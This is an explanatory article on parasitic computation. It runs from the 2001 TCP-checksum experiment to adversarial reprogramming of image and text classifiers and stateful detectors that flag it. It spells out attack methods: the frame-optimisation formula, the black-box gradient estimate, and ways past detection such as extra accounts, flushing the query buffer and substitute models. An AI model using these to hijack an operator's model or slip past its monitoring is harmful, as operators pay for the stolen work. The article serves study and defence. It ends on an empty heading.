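# Parasitic computation: using someone else's deployed AI model for your own work

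## Parasitic computing and who pays for it

Parasitic computing is the use of someone else's system to do one's own computation through interactions the system normally accepts, without running any of one's own code on it. The system's owner bears the cost, and the outsider keeps the result. The system can be an AI model that a company has deployed, such as a classifier that labels photographs or a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions. The owner built or bought the model for one job, the original task, and the outsider tries to make it do a different one. One example is adversarial reprogramming, which adds the same computed pattern to every input so that an unchanged model performs a new task. Another is asking a shop's chatbot to write software.

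The term "parasitic computing" comes from an experiment on ordinary web servers. Four researchers at the University of Notre Dame made servers in North America, Europe and Asia check candidate answers to a logic puzzle, without the servers' owners installing anything. The physicists Albert-László Barabási and Hawoong Jeong and the computer scientists Vincent Freeh and Jay Brockman reported the experiment in *Nature* in August 2001. Freeh (2002), in *Anatomy of a Parasitic Computer*, contrasted it with SETI@home, a project for which nearly 3 million people chose to run a program on their own computers that searched radio-telescope data. The Notre Dame method only required a machine to be on the internet.

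### A logic puzzle inside a packet

The puzzle is a satisfiability (SAT) problem. Solving it means assigning each variable in a logical formula a value of 1 (true) or 0 (false) so that the whole formula is true. The formula consists of clauses joined by AND, so every clause must be true. In 3-SAT, each clause involves three variables, as in (x1 OR x2 OR NOT x3). A proposed answer can be checked quickly by substituting its values into each clause, but finding a correct one is hard because n variables allow 2^n combinations and no known method solves 3-SAT in time polynomial in n. One machine can therefore list the candidates and have many others check them in parallel.

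The team used an easier version with two variables per clause for the demonstration, and explained separately how to extend the coding to 3-SAT. Their formula had 16 variables in eight clauses. Some clauses used AND, which is true when both variables are 1, and the rest used XOR, which is true when exactly one variable is 1.

The server did the checking with its TCP checksum. TCP, the transmission control protocol, is the set of rules computers use to deliver data reliably over the internet. The sender cuts a message into 16-bit words, adds them up, flips every bit of the total and writes the result into the packet's header. The receiver adds the words again, this time including the header value. Any number plus its flipped copy gives a row of 1s, so the total should be sixteen 1s if the packet arrived intact. If the total is anything else, the receiver discards the packet and sends no reply.

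Normally the sender computes a packet's checksum from the data the packet carries. The Notre Dame team wrote a candidate solution into the body of the packet and set the checksum in the header to a value that would be correct only if the candidate solved the formula.

1. The sender opens an ordinary connection to a web server. It then bypasses its own TCP software, which would have filled in the true checksum, and builds the packet by hand.
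2. Each variable takes up two bits in the body, a 0 followed by the variable's value. The two variables of a clause sit at the same position in two different words, so that the receiver will add them to each other.
3. Each such pair adds up to 00, 01 or 10. An XOR clause is true exactly when the pair gives 01, and an AND clause exactly when it gives 10. The leading 0 leaves room for the carry, so one clause never spills into the next.
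4. The operators in the formula therefore fix the total that every correct solution must have. The sender flips that total and writes it into the header, the same value in every packet.
5. The server adds up what it has received. A wrong candidate does not give all ones, and the server drops the packet as damaged. A right candidate passes, and the packet goes up to the web server software, which finds no valid request in it and sends back an error message.

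Any reply at all, even "page not found", tells the sender that the candidate was correct.

A version with four variables and four-bit words can be worked by hand, using a formula such as (x1 XOR x2) AND (x3 AND x4). The first word holds x1 and x3, and the second holds x2 and x4. In a correct solution, the two words add up to 0110, with 01 for the XOR clause and 10 for the AND clause, so the header value is 1001.

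| x1, x2, x3, x4 | First word | Second word | Sum | Sum plus 1001 | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0101 | 0001 | 0110 | 1111 | replies |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0001 | 0001 | 0010 | 1011 | silent |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0001 | 0100 | 0101 | 1110 | silent |

Testing every candidate takes sixteen packets. Only the packet in the first row and the one with its x1 and x2 values swapped get a reply. In a real packet, the sum also includes the other header fields. Freeh explains that the sender allows for this by computing the checksum over the header and the desired answer instead of the header and the body.

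The full-size experiment worked the same way with 65,536 candidates. The team's header value was 1001101001100110. Flipping its bits gives 01 10 01 01 10 01 10 01, which represents five XOR clauses and three AND clauses. Each XOR clause has two solutions and each AND clause has one, so 2^5 = 32 candidates should draw a reply. Science News reported at the time that only one candidate was valid, which does not fit that checksum. No two clauses share a variable, so anyone could solve this formula by hand, one clause at a time.

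No reply is weaker evidence than a reply, because the network sometimes loses a packet that held a correct answer. When the team repeatedly sent correct solutions to hosts on three continents, the share that went unanswered ranged from about 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 17,000. Freeh's general remedy was to resend the solution. If a correct solution goes unanswered with probability p, it goes unanswered n times in a row with probability p^n, which soon becomes negligible, though each repeat requires another packet.

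### What the sender spent

The method didn't save the sender any work, as its inventors acknowledged. Sending and receiving a message takes the sender hundreds of machine cycles, while the server contributes only a few additions and one comparison. Freeh put the overhead at several hundred times the benefit. The sender also had to write out all 2^n candidates, so the part of the problem that grows exponentially stayed on the sender's machine. Techdirt's *Stealth (Or Parasitic) Computing* (2001) relayed the researchers' comparison of the method to using the bathroom at a McDonald's on a road trip without buying any food.

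The team said that for the idea to be worthwhile, the sender must hand over more computation than it would need to solve the problem alone. They thought a richer protocol, perhaps one involving encryption, might make this possible. Freeh doubted that anyone could do it with the checksum, because the function is too simple.

*Implicit Simulations using Messaging Protocols*, a follow-up by Kohring, a researcher at the computer maker NEC, describes replacing web requests with pings, the short messages administrators use to check whether a device is reachable. A ping needs no connection, which eliminated most of the six messages he counted for each step of the Notre Dame method. In one experiment he ran Conway's Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbors are on, and assigned each of 100,000 cells to a different device on the internet. Updating the grid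 once took nearly 2,000 seconds, while a conventional program on one processor took under half a second. On his laboratory's faster internal network, he reached about 1,200 cell updates a second, while the half-second figure implies at least 200,000 a second for the processor.

His other experiment came much closer to matching the speed of the controlling workstation alone. He simulated a neural network of 512 units, in which each unit's next state depends on a weighted sum over all the others. Some printers, routers and switches in the laboratory skipped the checksum test and sent back a newly computed checksum, from which he could read the whole sum instead of only a yes or no. Each ping therefore performed about 500 additions, compared with about ten in the Life experiment. The simulation ran at 0.76 million updates a second, about seven times slower than the 5.5 million the workstation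 achieved alone.

Kohring still counted the neural-network run as a success. The workstation could prepare packets faster than the network could carry them, so it paused after each one and could do other work during the pauses. Whether a scheme helps the outsider can therefore depend on whether they need to save elapsed time or processor time.

### The net-gain test

The same reasoning gives a test for any parasitic scheme. Let w be the worth to the outsider of the work that one query brings, c the cost of encoding the query, sending it and reading the answer, and S the one-off cost of set-up. After n queries the outsider's net gain is

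n(w − c) − S.

This is positive only if w exceeds c and n exceeds S/(w − c). In the 2001 experiment, c was several hundred times w, so sending more packets only increased the loss. In Kohring's neural network, c was about seven times w, measured in elapsed time.

Frequent errors lower w, because the outsider must check the answers or ask again. The price of the cheapest honest way to get the same work done also caps w, because the outsider could pay that instead. The formula does not include the owner's loss, which can be large even when the outsider gains nothing, or too small to notice even when the outsider profits.

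### How owners pay for a deployed model

Inference, which means running a trained model on an input, takes far more arithmetic per message than a checksum. A one-line question that takes a few seconds to type can make a large language model perform many billions of operations. The ratio of computation obtained to effort spent, which defeated the 2001 scheme, now favors the outsider. The remaining questions are what that computation is worth and who pays for it.

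A deployed AI model usually involves three parties. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. More generally, the model provider hosts a model and charges for its use. The operator offers an application built on the model, such as a shop's help chatbot, and pays to run it. The user types the questions and often pays nothing. Sometimes one company is both provider and operator. An outsider who wants free work from a chatbot normally does so as a user, and the operator pays for it.

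Operators pay in one of two main ways, the first of which is by the hour. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, charges SageMaker customers for each hour that a machine keeps their model ready for requests, plus fees for storage and data transfer. An idle hour costs nearly as much as a busy one, so an outsider's query adds almost nothing to the bill. Outside traffic harms the operator when there is enough of it to slow the service for real customers or require renting another machine.

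Language models are more often priced per token, a unit of text that is typically a word or part of one, so every query adds to the bill. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. It included an example of an hour-long coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The tokens cost $0.50, and a charge for running the session brought the total to $0.58. At OpenAI's listed prices that autumn, the same number of tokens would cost $1.25 on GPT-6 Astra, its most expensive general model, and a little over one cent on GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest.

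With each request, the operator also pays for the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and the conversation so far, although providers discount text they have recently processed. Output costs five times as much as input on all the models just named, so a request for a long program costs the operator more than a question about opening hours.

To apply the net-gain test at these prices, suppose that an outsider spends $100 worth of time finding a way to get coding sessions of this size out of someone's chatbot, and that each session afterwards costs nothing extra. The outsider breaks even after 200 sessions if the chatbot runs on a model like Opus 5.5, and after 8,000 if it runs on a model priced like Luna. An outsider who types an off-topic question into a chat window needs no set-up and gains from the first answer, but the gain is worth only cents.

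### Denial of wallet and model copying

Two other kinds of misuse look similar in a server log. One is denial of wallet, which means running up a victim's usage bill to harm the victim. The attacker does not need the output and may ask for the longest possible nonsense. The net-gain test does not apply, because the attacker's goal is the victim's loss and the attacker may be willing to pay for it. A parasite wants the bill to stay small enough to escape the operator's notice, because otherwise the free work stops. The same query can serve either purpose, so an operator who sees only the bill may be unable to tell which it was.

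Model copying, also called model extraction, means sending a model many queries and training a second model on the answers until it behaves like the first. Once the copy is good enough, the copier stops querying the original and pays for their own inference. The owner loses a competitive advantage that may have been very expensive to build. In parasitic use, the user keeps running the owner's model, so the owner pays for each new piece of work.

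### Five questions for each case

Parasitic schemes differ enough that a single verdict on all of them would be of little use. We can compare them by asking five questions about each, starting with the 2001 experiment.

1. What access does the outsider need? The Notre Dame team needed the public address of a web server, and administrator rights on their own machine in order to build packets by hand. With models, the main divide is between black-box access, which means sending queries and reading the answers, and white-box access, which means knowing the model's weights, the numbers that training has set.
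2. What does set-up cost? Here it was a short program and a fresh connection to each server. Freeh later noted that many machines respond to a stray message of the kind that closes a connection, even when none is open. That cut the traffic to one packet out and at most one back, and it made any computer running TCP a possible host.
3. What work does the outsider gain? A handful of additions and a comparison per packet.
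4. Who pays? The servers' owners did, in amounts that the researchers called barely noticeable. The team warned that heavy use could delay a server's normal services much as a denial-of-service attack does, though Freeh judged the checksum method too laborious for the attacker to be effective that way. Jeong raised the matter of consent with Science News: what does an owner agree to by connecting a computer to the internet?
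5. What gives the outsider away? All but 32 of the 65,536 packets would reach their servers with a bad checksum, whereas ordinary traffic shows a bad one about once in a thousand messages. Three people at Notre Dame, Aaron Walters, Tom Slabach and Curt Freeland, wrote detection rules that catch this form of parasitic computing. Jeong thought it impossible to guard against every form, because a connected machine always has some function that a stranger can exploit.

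## A 2018 warning: image classifiers made to do another task

An image classifier performs billions of operations on every picture, compared with a few additions for a TCP checksum. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein of Google Brain showed that an outsider could use those operations for a different task without altering the model. They made six classifiers count squares, read handwritten digits and sort tiny photographs, tasks the models had not been trained to do. They presented this as the first attack of its kind and warned that it could lead to the theft of computing power from public services.

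Earlier attacks on classifiers used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model err, such as by labeling a panda a gibbon. The attacker in those cases wants either a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer, and learns nothing from it. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker doesn't know the answer and wants the model to work it out.

### How the attack works

The six models had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled images. Call such a model f. It takes a photograph and returns a label. The attacker wants a different function g, for example one that takes a small picture of white squares and returns the number of squares. An input map, h_f, turns the small picture into an image that f accepts. An output map, h_g, turns the label from f into an answer to the new task. The attack succeeds if, for every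 small picture x,

h_g(f(h_f(x))) = g(x).

The Google team fixed the output map in advance as an arbitrary table and left all the learning to the input map. The input map adds one pattern, the adversarial program P, to every picture:

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is a grid of adjustable numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). M is a mask of the same size, with 0 in the center and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The program is therefore blank in the middle, where the small picture goes. The team included the mask only to make the images easier to interpret, and the method doesn't need it. The function tanh squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, which is the range of pixel values the models accept. If X is a full-size image that is empty except for the small picture in its center, the attacker sends

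X_adv = X + P.

To find a good W, the attacker collects small pictures whose correct answers y are known and looks for the W that minimizes

−log Pr(h_g(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖².

Here the attacker reads the table in reverse, so h_g(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for the correct answer, and Pr is the model's probability for that label. The first term is zero when the model is certain of the right label and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The second term penalizes large values in W, which keeps the program from fitting quirks of the practice pictures, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

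The search resembles ordinary training, except that it changes W and leaves the model's weights fixed. At each step, the attacker runs a batch of framed pictures through the model, works backwards through its layers to calculate how a small change in each entry of W would affect the loss, and then adjusts W accordingly. Working backwards requires knowing the weights, so this is a white-box attack.

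In the counting task, each 36×36-pixel picture contained between one and ten squares, each nine pixels wide and in one of 16 possible positions. The team matched the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers one to ten, so "tench" meant one, "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten. The labels had no connection to the numbers, and the team could have picked any other ten. To count the squares in a picture that has three, the attacker places it in the center of a 299×299 image, where it covers about 1.5% of the area, and the program fills the rest. The model returns "white shark", which the attacker reads as three squares.

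### Why a fixed frame can change the task

The frame is the same for every picture, and it can make a model count squares only because the model is not purely linear. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score for a label is a sum over the small picture plus a sum over the frame. Because the frame's sum never changes, it could make the model favor "white shark" for every picture, but it could not affect how the model processes the squares.

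Deep networks have nonlinear steps between their layers, such as replacing every negative value with zero. Whether a value is negative can depend on the picture and the frame together, so the frame can influence which features of the picture reach the next layer.

### What the six models could do

The team trained a separate program for each model and each task. They tested counting on 100,000 images per model. The digits came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and trucks. The last column of the table gives digit accuracy for networks with random weights, which had never been trained on ImageNet. Those figures come from the version that Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2019) published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

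| Model | Counting squares | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Digits, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% | 45.39% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% | 18.61% |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% | 11.35% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% | 10.32% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% | 17.56% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% | 93.25% |

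Digit accuracy was almost the same on new images as on the training images, so the programs had not simply memorized the training set. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was well above the 10% expected from guessing, but only about as good as that of a typical fully connected network, a basic design that makes no use of an image's layout.

Five of the six untrained networks did badly, which suggests that the attack draws on something the model acquired in training. The team offered another possible explanation, that random weights may be so badly scaled that they make any search for a program difficult. The attack doesn't seem to depend on the new pictures looking like photographs. When the team scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, so that no shapes remained, the trained models still scored about 97%. They scored about 56% on scrambled CIFAR-10 photographs. The team inferred that an image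 classifier could probably process data from quite different fields too.

Adversarial training, a common defense, made almost no difference. Developers add adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. An Inception V3 model trained this way could still be made to read digits with 97.52% accuracy, compared with 97.53% for an ordinary one. The defense prepares a model for small changes that cause specific mistakes, but an adversarial program can be as large and conspicuous as the attacker likes.

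### Hiding the program in a photograph

A small picture in a wide patterned frame would look strange, so the team tested less visible versions on Inception V3 with the digit task. A program covering only 5% of the pixels still gave 83% accuracy, and one covering 24% gave 95%. Programs that changed each pixel very slightly also worked.

They then hid the digit as well as the program. They scrambled the digit's pixels in a fixed order, added the program, shrank the result to a small fraction of the normal pixel range and laid it over an ordinary ImageNet photograph:

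X_adv = clip(photograph + α tanh(shuffle(X) + W ⊙ shuffle(M)))

The small number α controls how faint the addition is, and "clip" limits pixel values to the permitted range. The result looked much like the original photograph, and the model still classified the hidden digits, though less accurately. A person checking uploads one at a time could easily miss the hidden digit. But the team used the same photograph for every digit, so it would appear repeatedly in the operator's log. They suggested that more elaborate schemes could be harder to detect, but did not test any version against a detector.

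### The paper's warnings

Elsayed and colleagues gave a cloud photo service as an example of how computing power could be stolen. An attacker might make the service's classifier solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, and use the answers to open accounts for sending spam. The researchers also named another major danger, which is that an attacker could use a provider's model for work that breaks the provider's ethical rules.

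"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" also speculated about recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. Some of these networks can in principle perform any computation. An attacker would need to find inputs that make the network add one to a counter, subtract one, and shift its attention to another part of the input when the counter reaches zero. Combining these operations would be enough to run any program. The experiments covered only image classifiers, so this remained a conjecture.

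The press soon reported the theft warning. VentureBeat's *Google Brain researchers demo method to hijack neural networks* (2018) repeated the CAPTCHA example and added cryptocurrency mining, though a model that returns one of 1,000 labels is poorly suited to mining. It also quoted the researchers' concern that an image or audio file might reprogram a phone's digital assistant, which has access to the owner's email and credit cards.

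In the ICLR version, Elsayed and colleagues described their attack as a form of parasitic computing and cited the 2001 experiment. They noted that the Notre Dame team exploited the rules of a communication protocol, while reprogramming exploits the model itself. They also compared it to a "weird machine", a computer security term for a system that will run arbitrary code if given carefully crafted inputs. An adversarial program is more limited because it works only inside the neural network and gives the attacker no control over the computer that runs the network.

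### What a white-box attacker can steal

Once the program exists, each query takes the attacker far less computation than it obtains. Framing a picture takes roughly 264,000 additions and reading the answer takes one lookup in a ten-row table, while Inception V3 performs several billion multiplications. In the 2001 experiment, by contrast, making a query took more work than it obtained.

The attack requires white-box access, which includes the model's weights, and this limits what an attacker gains from it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model themselves, put the same frame around the same pictures and get the same answers. They can also retrain part of the model for the new task, which an outsider working through a service cannot do. A white-box attacker who goes through the owner's service therefore steals only machine time and electricity.

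Set-up uses up much of that saving. To make Inception V3 count squares, the researchers ran 100,000 training steps on four processors, each handling 50 images per step. That makes 20 million passes through the model on the attacker's own hardware, each including the backward calculation. A query saves the attacker at most one forward pass, so breaking even would take more than 20 million free queries, or more than 230 days at one query a second. The CIFAR-10 program for the same model took 90 million passes, equivalent to nearly three years of queries at that rate. The researchers had no reason to minimize training, so an attacker who did might need far fewer passes.

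The work obtained also had very little practical value. A few lines of code could count the squares by checking the 16 positions, and the CIFAR-10 results only matched those of a basic network that an attacker could train directly. The team chose a simple setup to make the results easy to interpret, and achieved its aim of showing that the attack was possible.

These objections weaken both of the main warnings. A spammer who had the weights of a capable vision model could solve CAPTCHAs on their own computer, and would use the photo service only to save computing time. Someone whose project breaks a provider's rules could also run a private copy, which no provider would monitor.

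One white-box case remains plausible. If an operator builds a free service on a model with public weights, as all six ImageNet models had, an attacker could prepare the program on a private copy and use the operator's machines for most of the work. Isaac and Reno (2023), two engineers at Ericsson, pointed out a similar weakness in relation to other attacks in *AI Product Security*. Attackers can study a public model for as long as they like before they approach a product built on it.

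### What changes without the weights

The theft claim is more credible when the attacker has only black-box access, because the attack then gives them the use of a model they cannot run themselves.

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, made models that sort text, for instance by topic or sentiment, do a different task. Text has no pixels to add to, so their program replaces each word or letter of the new text with one from the original task's vocabulary, taking its neighbors into account. In the black-box version, the attacker knows the vocabulary but sees only the label the model returns. Each correct answer gets a reward of +1 and each wrong one gets −1, and training gradually favors the replacements that lead to higher rewards.

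They considered using a full translation model as a more powerful input map, but rejected it. Training and running one would take at least about as much computation as a new classifier for the attacker's task, which in their words "defeats the purpose". Such an input map would therefore fail the net-gain test.

In *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) applied the method to commercial image services. They built their programs by sending many slightly different versions of the same framed picture and comparing the returned scores. Clarifai, an AI company, offered models that flag nudity, drugs and gore. The researchers also made a traffic-sign model with Microsoft's Custom Vision, which trains a classifier on images the customer supplies. They then reprogrammed these models to recognize autism from brain-scan data and to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of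 the retina. The table gives their most accurate result for each combination.

| Service and original task | New task | Queries | Accuracy | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, content moderation | Autism | 23,800 | 67.32% | $23.04 |
| Clarifai, content moderation | Eye disease | 26,400 | 72.75% | $31.68 |
| Clarifai, nudity filter | Autism | 24,000 | 65.70% | $23.20 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 10,230 | 67.80% | $20.46 |

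For the Microsoft model, the text of the paper gives 69.15% instead of the 67.80% in its results table.

These tasks were harder than counting squares, and labeled medical images are scarce. On ImageNet models they ran themselves, Tsai and colleagues found that reprogramming could do better than retraining. With ResNet 50, black-box reprogramming reached 70.33% accuracy on the autism task, while conventional retraining reached 52.88%, barely better than chance. Reprogramming may therefore be more useful to an outsider than the 2018 tasks suggested.

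The results from the commercial services were less impressive. An earlier specialized autism classifier scored 69.40%. For eye disease, a ResNet 50 that the researchers trained from scratch reached 73.44%, slightly better than the reprogrammed Clarifai model, though it had twice as many training images. On these two tasks, an outsider had a legitimate alternative at least about as accurate as the commercial model.

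The payments are another reason to doubt that this was theft. The researchers paid the listed price for every query, roughly $1 per thousand on Clarifai and $2 per thousand on Microsoft, and would have kept paying for each new scan. Neither company bore the cost of someone else's work. Theft was not the aim of Tsai and colleagues, who presented the method as a cheap way to reuse a model when data are scarce. In the Microsoft case, they had ordered the traffic-sign model themselves.

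According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Clarifai gave users 2,500 free queries, then charged more than $2.40 per thousand. The smallest Clarifai run by Tsai and colleagues took 11,900 queries, almost five times the free allowance, so an attacker would have needed several accounts just to build the program without paying.

The theft warning fits best when someone other than the person sending the queries pays for them. Suppose a free photo app sends its users' pictures to a metered service and shows them the labels and scores. If a user reprogrammed the model through the app, the operator would pay for both the set-up and the later work. None of these experiments tested this. The app would have to let one user send thousands of near-identical pictures, and pass them along without resizing or compressing them enough to destroy the program.

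Security writers have nonetheless treated the danger as established. Alex Shepherd, reviewing the three research papers in a guest post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, wrote that the work on Clarifai and Microsoft confirmed the 2018 prediction of risks to service providers, and noted the low cost. That work did show that an outsider can redirect a commercial model with queries alone, but the cost Shepherd noted was money the researchers paid to the providers. Isaac and Reno list reprogramming as one of four threats specific to AI, and advise operators to protect access to the model and its weights, update the model regularly and watch for unusual behavior. Updating may help because each program is fitted to one set of weights, so a new version could force the attacker to pay for set-up again. Both accounts illustrate the threat with researchers' demonstrations, and neither describes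 a case of someone stealing computing power this way.

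## Detecting reprogramming from a user's queries

An attacker who can only query a classifier must send it thousands of pictures to build an adversarial program, and many of those pictures are near-copies of one another. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) used this similarity to detect the attack. Their defense is stateful, meaning it records past queries and compares each new one with them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) designed the method, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, to catch people building adversarial examples. Zheng, Feng and colleagues called their version the first effective defense against black-box reprogramming. The only earlier defense they knew of randomized parts of the model, and its developers had tested it only against attackers who knew the weights.

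### Why the queries look alike

Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate how changes to the frame would affect the loss, which Tsai and colleagues did by comparing the scores for slightly different versions of a framed picture. For one picture, the estimate of this gradient is

ĝ = (b / qμ) Σ [L(x + μuⱼ) − L(x)] uⱼ, summed over j = 1 to q.

Here x is the framed picture and L(x) is the loss, which the attacker computes from the returned scores. Each uⱼ is a random direction of length 1, and μ is the step size. The term in brackets is the change in loss after one step. Multiplying each change by its uⱼ and adding the results gives a direction in which the loss rises, so the attacker adjusts the frame the opposite way. Dividing by μ turns each change into a slope, dividing by q takes the average, and b sets the overall scale.

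Each estimate takes q + 1 queries, one for x and one for each direction. A smaller q saves queries but makes the estimate less reliable. Zheng and colleagues mostly set q between 45 and 65, and μ at 0.1. Their 224×224 color images contain 150,528 values, so a step of length 0.1 typically changes each value by about 0.0003 on a scale from −1 to 1, too little for a person to tell the copies apart.

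### How the detector works

1. A small neural network, the similarity encoder, turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. Its training uses pairs of ImageNet photographs, moving the lists for two pictures of the same class closer together and pushing those for different classes apart. Comparing raw pixels would be slower, and a slight shift or rotation could make two similar pictures seem far apart.
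2. The detector stores the list in a buffer of that user's past queries.
3. Once the buffer holds k queries, the detector finds the k nearest to each new one and averages their distances from it.
4. If the average falls below a threshold ρ, the detector flags an attack. The operator bans the account and clears the buffer, and the attacker has to open another account to continue.

Both teams used k = 50. Chen and colleagues found that a larger k allowed a higher threshold for the same number of false alarms, but the benefit leveled off at around 50. A larger k also delays detection, because the detector can't flag anything until it has stored k queries. Zheng and colleagues set ρ so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs arriving in random order. Raising ρ catches more attackers but also flags more innocent customers.

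To score the detector, they counted its detections, D, over Q attack queries. Each detection uses up at least k + 1 queries, so D cannot exceed Q/(k + 1). The normalized detection rate is

σ* = (k + 1)D / Q.

Their example has ten queries, a to j, with k = 3. The detector stores a, b and c, then compares d with them. If the average distance is below ρ, it records a detection and clears all four. Otherwise, it keeps d and compares e with the three nearest of the four stored queries. After a detection at d, queries e, f and g fill the buffer again, and h can trigger a second detection. That leaves only i and j, too few for a third, so the number of detections D is at most 2 and σ* is at most 4 × 2/10 = 0.8.

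With k = 50, a σ* of 50% means that the attacker loses an account every 102 queries on average, instead of every 51. It does not mean that half of all attackers escape.

### What the experiments found

The researchers reprogrammed two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet 50, for two medical tasks: the eye-disease task that Tsai and colleagues had used, and sorting photographs of skin lesions into seven types. The frame took up about a fifth of each image. In a preliminary comparison, which also included Inception V3, black-box programs came within two percentage points of white-box ones when the attacker had enough training pictures.

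They also tested an attacker who first builds the program on a substitute model with known weights, then refines it with a few queries to the target. AlexNet and ResNet 50 each served as the substitute for the other. The table compares the longest direct attack on each model with the shortest attack that used a substitute.

| Target and new task | Attack | Queries | Accuracy | Detections | σ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
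| AlexNet, eye disease | Direct | 134,400 | 79.25% | 2,266 | 85.99% |
| AlexNet, eye disease | Substitute | 14,400 | 79.96% | 208 | 73.67% |
| ResNet 50, eye disease | Direct | 134,400 | 78.17% | 2,237 | 84.89% |
| ResNet 50, eye disease | Substitute | 14,400 | 77.64% | 193 | 68.35% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | Direct | 51,480 | 79.72% | 980 | 97.09% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | Substitute | 4,680 | 78.71% | 78 | 85.00% |
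| ResNet 50, skin lesions | Direct | 51,480 | 79.11% | 973 | 96.39% |
| ResNet 50, skin lesions | Substitute | 4,680 | 75.86% | 73 | 79.55% |

Across all runs, σ* ranged from 82.9% to 97.1% for direct attacks and from 68.4% to 89.1% for attacks that started from a substitute. Using a substitute cut the number of accounts by about 90%, mainly because the attacker sent far fewer queries.

The direct attacks might need even more accounts than the table suggests. Each query total equals q + 1 times the number of test pictures, which is one pass through the test set, but the procedure the researchers describe makes ten passes through the training set. For eye disease, that would take at least 1.38 million queries. The researchers don't explain the difference.

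The test of the substitute attack unusually favored the attacker because both models were trained on the same data. The attack was also hardly worth carrying out because, as in the white-box attacks of 2018, the attacker already had a model to run privately, and the program reached 79% to 81% accuracy on it. The researchers don't report how well the program worked on the target before refinement. If it worked well enough, the attacker could skip refinement, and the detector would have no set-up queries to find.

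In the journal version of the paper, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested an attacker who adds random noise to disguise the queries. Even the faintest noise reduced accuracy from 78–79% to 18–23% in the longer runs, while σ* remained between 47% and 80%. Stronger noise hid most or all of the queries but left the program almost useless. We would expect this from the estimator, because even the faintest noise changed the picture over 100 times as much as the attacker's own step. However, this was a fairly easy test for the detector. When Chen and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise against their original version, random noise was among the least useful to the attacker.

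### False alarms

The 0.1% false-alarm rate was a chosen setting, and neither version of the reprogramming paper measures how often the detector would ban real customers. At that rate, a customer who sent all 50,000 photographs in the calibration set would trigger about 50 detections, and a single detection is enough to get an account banned. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate.

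Real customers also don't send photographs at random. A bird-watcher may upload hundreds of pictures of birds, and the encoder is trained to place pictures of the same class close together. In the substitute attacks with q = 5, the attacker sends only six near-copies of each picture per pass, so at least 45 of a query's 50 nearest neighbors must come from other pictures. The detector was therefore reacting to more than near-copies, perhaps to the shared frame or to the similarity between retina photographs. If it was reacting to that similarity, it might also ban a clinic that sends ordinary retina photographs.

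### What a ban costs the attacker

The defense assumes that opening an account requires something such as a fee, a phone number or a valid credit card. In the experiments, the attacker got between about 52 and 75 queries from each account before losing it. Both teams cited a price of $1.50 per thousand queries for Google's image service, which makes those queries worth 8 to 11 cents. If the service provides them free, an attacker loses money when each new account costs more than that to open.

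This raises the set-up cost S in the net-gain test. If an account costs $1, the attack on AlexNet that used a substitute for the eye-disease task would cost $208 in accounts, and the direct attack would cost $2,266. At Google's price, the attacker would need about 139,000 free queries afterwards to recover the $208. An attacker who can open accounts for free avoids this cost, and the detector never checks the first 50 queries on any account.

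Operators have to decide how long to keep the query history. Zheng and colleagues assumed an unlimited buffer and named this as their main limitation. If the buffer is limited, an attacker could send unrelated pictures until the old queries drop out. They estimated that with a 10,000-query buffer, this would cost about $1,000 for the skin-lesion attack that was detected 73 times. At the same price per query, the attack's own 4,680 queries would cost about $7.

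Chen and colleagues calculated that storing the encoded queries of a user who sends the maximum 1,800 a minute for 100 hours would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost $0.14 a month. Comparing each new query with all 10.8 million stored ones would be more demanding, since it takes nearly 3 billion multiplications, roughly as many as classifying the picture. A shorter history or a faster approximate search would reduce that number. Keeping records of customers' pictures also creates a privacy risk, although the encoder makes it unnecessary to store the pictures themselves.

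### Using a finished program

All these experiments concern building a program. The attacker steals useful work after the program is finished, by sending each new picture once, with no near-copies. Neither version of the paper tests the detector on this traffic.

The frame stays the same, so the detector might still notice it. That seems more likely when the frame covers more than 98% of the image, as in the layout Elsayed and colleagues used for counting squares, than when it covers a fifth. The substitute results suggest that pictures in a shared frame can look similar enough to trigger a ban, but the attacker was still adjusting the program in those runs. An attacker could also build the program on one set of accounts and use it on others.

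### Newer detectors

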